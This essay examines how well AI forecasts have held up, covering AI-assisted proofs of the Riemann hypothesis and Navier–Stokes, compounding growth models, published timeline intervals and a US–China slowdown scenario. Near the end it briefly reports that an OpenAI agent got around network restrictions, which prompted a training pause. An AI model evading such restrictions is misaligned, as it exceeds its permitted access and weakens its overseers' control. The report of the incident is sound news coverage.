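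Forecasters underestimated AI sales, but revenue is weak evidence of AI's wider economic effects. Customers can spend heavily on a product before it makes them more productive, and some of the money replaces other spending. None of these surveys includes a resolved question about GDP growth or the share of jobs that AI has taken over. The 2030 growth forecasts from Karger and colleagues' respondents will not resolve for more than three years.

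### A test from mathematics

McLau's forecast for 2025 was wrong by less than a year. Sevilla had thought AI would probably do most of the work on one famous open problem by 2030. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

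Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such a proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Experts had already vetted how Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

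Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also checked the proof and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Anthropic staff released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and it passed his checks the next day. The proof could be wrong only if all of these checking programs missed the same error.

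Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to it still relies on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge admits he doesn't yet fully understand. This is close to what Sevilla predicted, and it came four years before the date he gave.

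The status of the Navier–Stokes problem is less clear. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with a smooth flow reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem statement allows this kind of answer.

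About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI then used another of its models to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody had independently verified it yet.

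On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times reported within about a week that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize Problem, wrote cautiously in September that Navier–Stokes had "apparently been settled" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). In December, it welcomed the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof but referred only to "claims" about Navier–Stokes (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

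The institute has not awarded a prize for either. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a recognised publication, and that at least two years must pass and mathematicians must generally accept it. If LEAP's question requires the institute's approval, it can't resolve before late 2028. If a correct proof with substantial help from AI is enough, the Riemann proof has already resolved it.

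In that case, LEAP's panel was not wrong to give the event a 60% chance, but its forecast implied a low chance of it happening so soon. If the annual chance was constant from September 2025, 60% by the end of 2040 means about 6% a year, or 8% by the end of 2026. Sevilla gave no probability, but 60% by the end of 2030 would imply 20% by the end of 2026. A proof this early was therefore two to three times as likely on that version of his view as on the panel's. This is useful evidence for the faster forecast, but it does not rule out the slower one.

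Superforecasters were also surprised. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026. A single miss at those odds doesn't show that their judgement is poor. Similar misses on most of their resolved questions about AI would be more worrying.

It is uncertain how far success in mathematics predicts success elsewhere, because computers can check proofs but can't check much of the work done in offices. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Riemann proof is therefore a better reason to expect earlier automation of research with clear answers than of all cognitive work.

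### What five years can show about fifteen

Research on other subjects gives some idea of how far ahead people can forecast with skill. In 2023 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published a study of forecasts about world politics, made in 1988 and 1997 and looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage even over shorter periods.

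This suggests a good record on short-range forecasts is some reason to trust a longer-range forecast on the same subject. However, Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI changes much faster, so skill at forecasting it may fade sooner.

A forecaster's successes may also share one cause. Someone who assumed in 2021 that companies would keep scaling up AI could have been right about compute, revenue and test scores, but those are closer to one success than three. If companies can't keep scaling at that pace in the 2030s, all three forecasts could fail together.

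Errors about speed also matter more over longer periods. If events move at 65% to 90% of a scenario's pace, an event it places two years ahead arrives three to 13 months late, and one it places 15 years ahead arrives 20 months to eight years late. The proportional error is the same, but only the two-year forecast would still look roughly right.

People who extend measured trends have earned more trust than the large panels when forecasting AI revenue and AI's progress in mathematics two or three years ahead. Their dates for full automation deserve less trust, because those also depend on how much ability full automation requires. Their forecasts of economic growth in the late 2030s deserve the least, because neither AI forecasters nor economists have a comparable record of predicting it. Even comparing the 2030 growth forecasts with actual growth will mostly show how the economy responds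 to AI that still leaves people a great deal of work.

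## Why the range of forecasts widens after 2035

Sevilla and Edelman expect the US economy to grow by 4% a year in 2030, while the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects about 2.5%. If each rate held for five years, the economy would end up about 8% larger under the faster forecast than under the slower one. For the five years after 2035, forecasts run from about 2% a year to 30%, and the economy would end up more than three times as large under the highest forecast as under the lowest. The range widens for several reasons, some of which affect forecasts of dates much less than forecasts of quantities.

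### Small differences in speed

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, but METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months. The table extrapolates both rates from the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each | Ratio between the two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 9 | 5.1 | 14 |
| 2032 | 18 | 10.3 | 210 |
| 2035 | 27 | 15.4 | 3,000 |
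| 2040 | 42 | 24 | 260,000 |

The gap grows this large only if progress stays fast or slow throughout. Suppose instead that each year has an even chance of being fast or slow, regardless of the year before. After nine years, the result would typically be within a factor of about 4 of the middle value, compared with a factor of about 55 if the speed never changed. Real differences in speed probably last for years, because their main causes, such as growth in computing power, change slowly.

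Compounding affects dates much less. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon reaches ten years of full-time work after 10.7 doublings, which take 3.6 years at the faster rate and 6.2 years at the slower one. Two forecasters can therefore disagree by a factor of 3,000 about the horizon in 2035 but by less than three years about when AI will manage a ten-year task.

Most forecasts for the years before 2035 give the date of a milestone. For later years, forecasters estimate how many robots there will be, how much research AI will do or how large the economy will become. Small errors in the growth rate affect estimates of these quantities much more than they affect estimates of dates.

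### Two futures and one average

A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI will have taken over AI research by 2035 has to combine two very different futures. Annual growth of 2% would raise output in 2040 to 1.10 times its 2035 level, while 10% growth would raise it to 1.61 times and 30% growth to 3.71 times.

If a forecaster thinks annual economic growth from 2035 to 2040 is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, the average forecast for output in 2040 is 2.41 times the 2035 level. That corresponds to steady growth of 19% a year, but a government that planned for 19% would be wrong in either case.

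The median is no more helpful. It is 1.10 if the forecaster gives the slow future a 51% chance, but 3.71 if the fast future has a 51% chance. Two forecasters who put the chance of the fast future at 45% and 55% nearly agree, yet one would publish a median growth rate of 2% and the other 30%. Forecasts for 2040 are therefore more informative when they give the probability of each future and the growth expected in it.

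Ordinary uncertainty about growth adds little by comparison. In the slow future, growth of 3% instead of 2% would make the 2040 economy only 5% larger.

A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast says AI progress could go one of two ways from around 2030, but hesitates to predict which. AI systems could become so expensive to enlarge that progress slows radically, or automation could raise growth, with the extra output used to pay for more automation.

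The two futures are this far apart only if automated research has a large effect on the economy. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed mostly doubt that it will. Rapid AI progress would add only one percentage point to their median growth forecast for the late 2040s, which would make the economy about 5% larger after five years. Shortages of robots and other bottlenecks could also lead to many outcomes in between, such as the 10% that Sevilla expects, which would make the average less misleading.

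### Equations that run to infinity

A simple equation for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with output, is

growth rate = *g* × (output ÷ starting output)^*b*,

where *g* is the growth rate at the start. If *b* is 0, growth stays constant. If *b* is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from 10% growth, the first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and the next takes one and a quarter. However many more doublings follow, the total time stays below ten years but gets ever closer to it. The equation therefore gives infinite output after ten years.

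For other positive values of *b*, output becomes infinite after 1 / (*b* × *g*) years. The table starts with 10% growth in 2035 and assumes continuous compounding, so constant growth gives slightly more than the 1.61 above.

| *b* | Growth rate in 2040 | Output in 2040 (2035 = 1) | Output in 2044 | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.65 | 2.5 | Never |
| 0.25 | 11.4% | 1.71 | 2.8 | 2075 |
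| 0.5 | 13.3% | 1.78 | 3.3 | 2055 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 | 10 | 2045 |

In 2040, output with *b* at 0.25 is only about 3.5% higher than with constant growth. The two equations would be hard to tell apart with five years of data, even though only the first reaches infinite output, which it does in 2075.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date. Something it leaves out, such as land, energy or the time people need to make decisions, will start to limit growth. The equation can't show when that will happen or what growth will be like afterwards.

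One such date, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. In a 1960 *Science* paper, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to about 2,000 years of population estimates, and it gave an infinite world population on that day. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) explains that von Foerster meant the date as a warning about extending an accelerating trend, and that it marked the limit of the model.

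According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the equation beat many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and the world's population began to fall behind it only around 1993. But the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, so the equation kept giving good forecasts for about 25 years after the acceleration behind it had ended. A forecaster who extends an accelerating trend in AI could likewise see little sign for years that the acceleration has ended.

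Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a similar equation to the world's economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks, representing events such as plagues and wars, and hoped they would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The fitted model still gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, and only a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that it never does. That chance is so small because the calculation assumes the equation is correct.

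The equation already fits recent growth poorly. Roodman's simplest trend line puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies that *b* is about 0.56. With that value, and with output becoming infinite in 2047, the economy should have been growing by about 6.4% a year in 2019. Output had actually taken 19 years to double by then, an average growth rate of about 3.7% a year. The model also underestimates nineteenth-century growth, so it has missed large changes in both directions.

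The Epoch AI speakers disagree about how to interpret the slower period. One points out that growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating during the last century, and thinks AI could meet a similar obstacle later. The other sees the slowdown as brief compared with 10,000 years of acceleration.

They also disagree about how long a world with billions of robots would need to capture all the sun's energy, which they put at about 100 trillion times present energy use. One suggests five years or less, which would require energy use to grow at least 600-fold every year. The other expects it to take longer. If energy use grew 3% a year, it would take about 1,100 years.

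Roodman thinks AI could cause another economic explosion if the historical pattern continues, but Vox quotes him as saying "it wouldn't reach infinity". In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources, and an explosion can then turn into a collapse. Because of this instability, the range for the late 2030s should include a shrinking economy as well as slow growth.

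Steady growth isn't a safe assumption either. Roodman (2026) argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Steady growth of 2% also needs an explanation, and whatever has kept it steady might not last once machines can do research.

An infinite time horizon is less strange than infinite output. But in a discussion with readers of the AI Futures Project, a physicist objected that no finite machine could have an infinite horizon. He thought an AI with a horizon of about ten years would already be superhuman, since few engineers spend more than ten years of their careers on actual engineering.

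Another reader answered that an AI would have an infinite horizon if it could do things that people couldn't do in any amount of time, just as people can solve problems that no mouse ever could. Since horizons are measured in human working time, an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI's abilities could no longer be measured on that scale. The physicist's alternative, steady exponential growth towards a lower requirement, is still reasonable, and Kokotajlo agreed that the model allows for it.

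### Dates that could slip by decades

Many forecasters think AI could arrive soon but also see a substantial chance that it will take decades. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should do the same. Well-informed people still disagree after years of argument, so anyone who gives a narrow range must be confident that many of them are wrong. Most of these well-informed people are also very unsure of their own dates.

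The table collects published intervals, including Ord's. Rows with different milestones or different interval widths aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Early end | Central date | Late end | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 80% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 80% |
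| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 80% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | TED-AI | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 | 80% |
| Edelman, 2025 | All cognitive tasks, as cheaply as a person | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 or 2050 | 90% |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 | 80% |
| LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 50% |
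| Cotra, 2020 | AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year | – | 2050 | After 2100 | 80% |

The last row comes from Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which reports that Cotra gave a chance of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

Most of the intervals extend much further after the central date than before it. Halstead's interval starts two years before his median and ends 21 years after it. All the intervals in the table start between 2027 and 2039, but their end dates span almost a century.

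This shape determines what a forecaster should expect if a milestone is late. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI by US presidential term. The last column of the table gives the chance that TED-AI arrives in each term if it hasn't arrived earlier.

| Period | Chance of arrival | Chance if it hasn't arrived earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
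| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – |

If TED-AI hasn't arrived by January 2033, there is a 65% chance that it won't arrive before 2037 either. Halstead's forecast for the Automated Coder implies an even longer wait. He now expects it in about two years, and gives it an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035 and a 90% chance by January 2050. If it hasn't arrived by January 2035, his forecast implies a 50% chance that it will take at least another 15 years.

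If the milestone has not arrived by 2035, the forecast is for a long wait, partly because growth in computing power will probably have slowed by then. The delay would also be evidence about how hard the problem is. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that present methods are good enough, and a 95% chance that the milestone arrives by 2035 if they are. If AI needs a fundamental breakthrough instead, the chance by 2035 is only 10%. If 2035 then passes without the milestone, the probability that AI needs a breakthrough rises from 20% to 82%. The new forecast would be much less precise, because nobody has a measured trend for when breakthroughs happen.

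More evidence should make forecasts more precise on average, but not in every case. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should narrow the range if progress stays on schedule or speeds up, but could widen it if progress looks slow. So a forecaster who is less certain of the date in 2032 than in 2026 may have responded sensibly to the evidence.

Ord's argument for wide ranges is strongest for AI that transforms the world, because such a transformation also depends on physical work, politics and how quickly people adopt AI. It is weaker for the Automated Coder, where surveys of AI companies' staff, company revenue and recent results can show whether progress is on schedule. Expert disagreement is also a weaker reason for a wide range when some experts answered before the latest evidence appeared. LEAP's AGI forecasts, for example, were made before METR's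 findings at Anthropic.

### *AI 2040* and the choice to slow down

Neither the AI Futures Project's dates nor Sevilla and Edelman's most likely scenario accounts for governments slowing AI development. Such a slowdown could make either forecast wrong even if the forecasters understood the technology correctly.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how this might happen, though the project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

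Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down about 98.5% of the existing ones. They would move these chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, so neither has to trust the other. In the early 2030s, they would let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together. They would then pause AI progress in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

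Around 2040 in the scenario, governments give AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says this timing is "just for narrative flow". It adds that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should let them take that long. The date in the title is therefore not a forecast of how long the safety work will take.

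The economy still grows quickly in the scenario despite the delay. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report, in their published interview with Kokotajlo, that growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, with an agreed limit of one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Five years of growth at the limit would make the economy 32 times as large, compared with 3.71 times at 30% a year. Forecasters who expect governments to restrict superintelligence still need to consider growth separately, because people could use less powerful AI very widely.

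A failed agreement could also make AI progress faster than if nobody had slowed it. Kokotajlo points out that countries would keep building computing power during a pause. If the agreement then collapsed, they could resume the race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power. He therefore wants the agreement to require countries to destroy data centres built after it began. It is doubtful that they would do so in a crisis, which adds to the uncertainty about what would follow a pause.

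Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even a 20% chance would shift a forecast's late dates much more than its centre. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 90% chance by 2035 if nobody slows it down, and a 20% chance that an agreement delays it until at least 2040. The overall chance by 2035 falls to 72%. The late end of an 80% interval moves from 2035 to some time after 2040, and the forecaster can't say when without guessing how long the agreement would last.

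Richard Ngo criticizes *AI 2040* for mixing forecast with advice. He calls it an "optimistic forecast" because it describes a good future that its authors consider plausible. Readers can't tell which parts the authors want, which they merely accept and which they include for realism. For example, the handover to AI in 2040 might be the best outcome they can imagine, or only the best one they think politicians would agree to.

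Ngo would prefer a much slower handover of control to AI and advised the project to remove every date that falls after the start of the agreement. He worries that people who hear only the title will think the project recommends giving AIs control by 2040.

The AI Futures Project clearly labels the whole scenario as a recommendation and gives its probability separately, which partly answers Ngo. But readers still don't know how to interpret individual dates. Ngo is right that the later dates depend too much on research results and voters' choices to be useful as forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's explanation of the timing supports him.

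Ngo also questions the assumption that the United States and China will race unless they reach a deal. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence. American politicians would worry about which party benefits from AI, and Chinese leaders would worry about losing control over their population. Each government might then slow development for its own reasons. If he is right, a slowdown is more likely than a US–China treaty.

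Ord argues in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that incentives alone don't determine how societies act, because they have developed strong norms against things they are able to do. Forecasters who assume that companies and governments will always take the most profitable course may therefore be too confident.

The events of 2026 show that AI companies will pause training, at least briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training in August and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment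 and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training.

Governments have taken smaller steps. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries will talk about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

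None of these measures limits how fast AI can improve over the next decade. If ability doubles every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about an eighth of a doubling. The pauses matter more as evidence that companies will stop after a serious incident. A worse incident or an election could lead to a pause of years, and forecasters can't predict either by extending a trend.

Politics also becomes harder to predict the further ahead a forecast goes. Ord notes that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, a financial bubble may have burst and put some of those companies out of business, China may have overtaken the West in chips or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Language models like today's did not exist nine years before he wrote. A forecast for 2040 has to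 allow for many combinations of these changes.

### Whether 2035 is a special year

Sevilla and Edelman's range widens after 2035 because they chose 2034 and 2035 as the most likely dates for automating cognitive work. A critic could object that nothing about 2035 itself makes the future harder to forecast, since the range would have widened in a different year if they had chosen different dates.

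Compounding widens a forecast gradually from the start. Uncertainty about whether AI will have automated cognitive work by a given year has a larger effect, which is greatest when the probability is near 50%. If growth would be 2% without automation and 30% with it, the standard deviation of the growth forecast is 8.4 percentage points when the probability of automation is 10%, 14 points when it is 50%, and 8.4 points when it is 90%.

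Forecasters disagree about when the chance reaches 50%. Edelman puts it at about 2035, and Sevilla possibly as late as 2044. LEAP's median expert doesn't expect the chance of AGI to reach 50% until the late 2050s. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65% if there is no deliberate slowdown, so in their view the range is already close to its widest at the end of 2027.

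Automation would take time to affect the economy, so growth forecasts would spread out somewhat later than forecasts of what AI can do, though the delay might be short. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, growth in the year to January 2030 is 2.4% if AI has modest effects and 15.4% if it has extreme ones. If the fastest view is right, the gap between 4% and 2.5% for 2030 greatly understates the uncertainty, and the range that most forecasters expect in the late 2030s could appear before the end of this decade.
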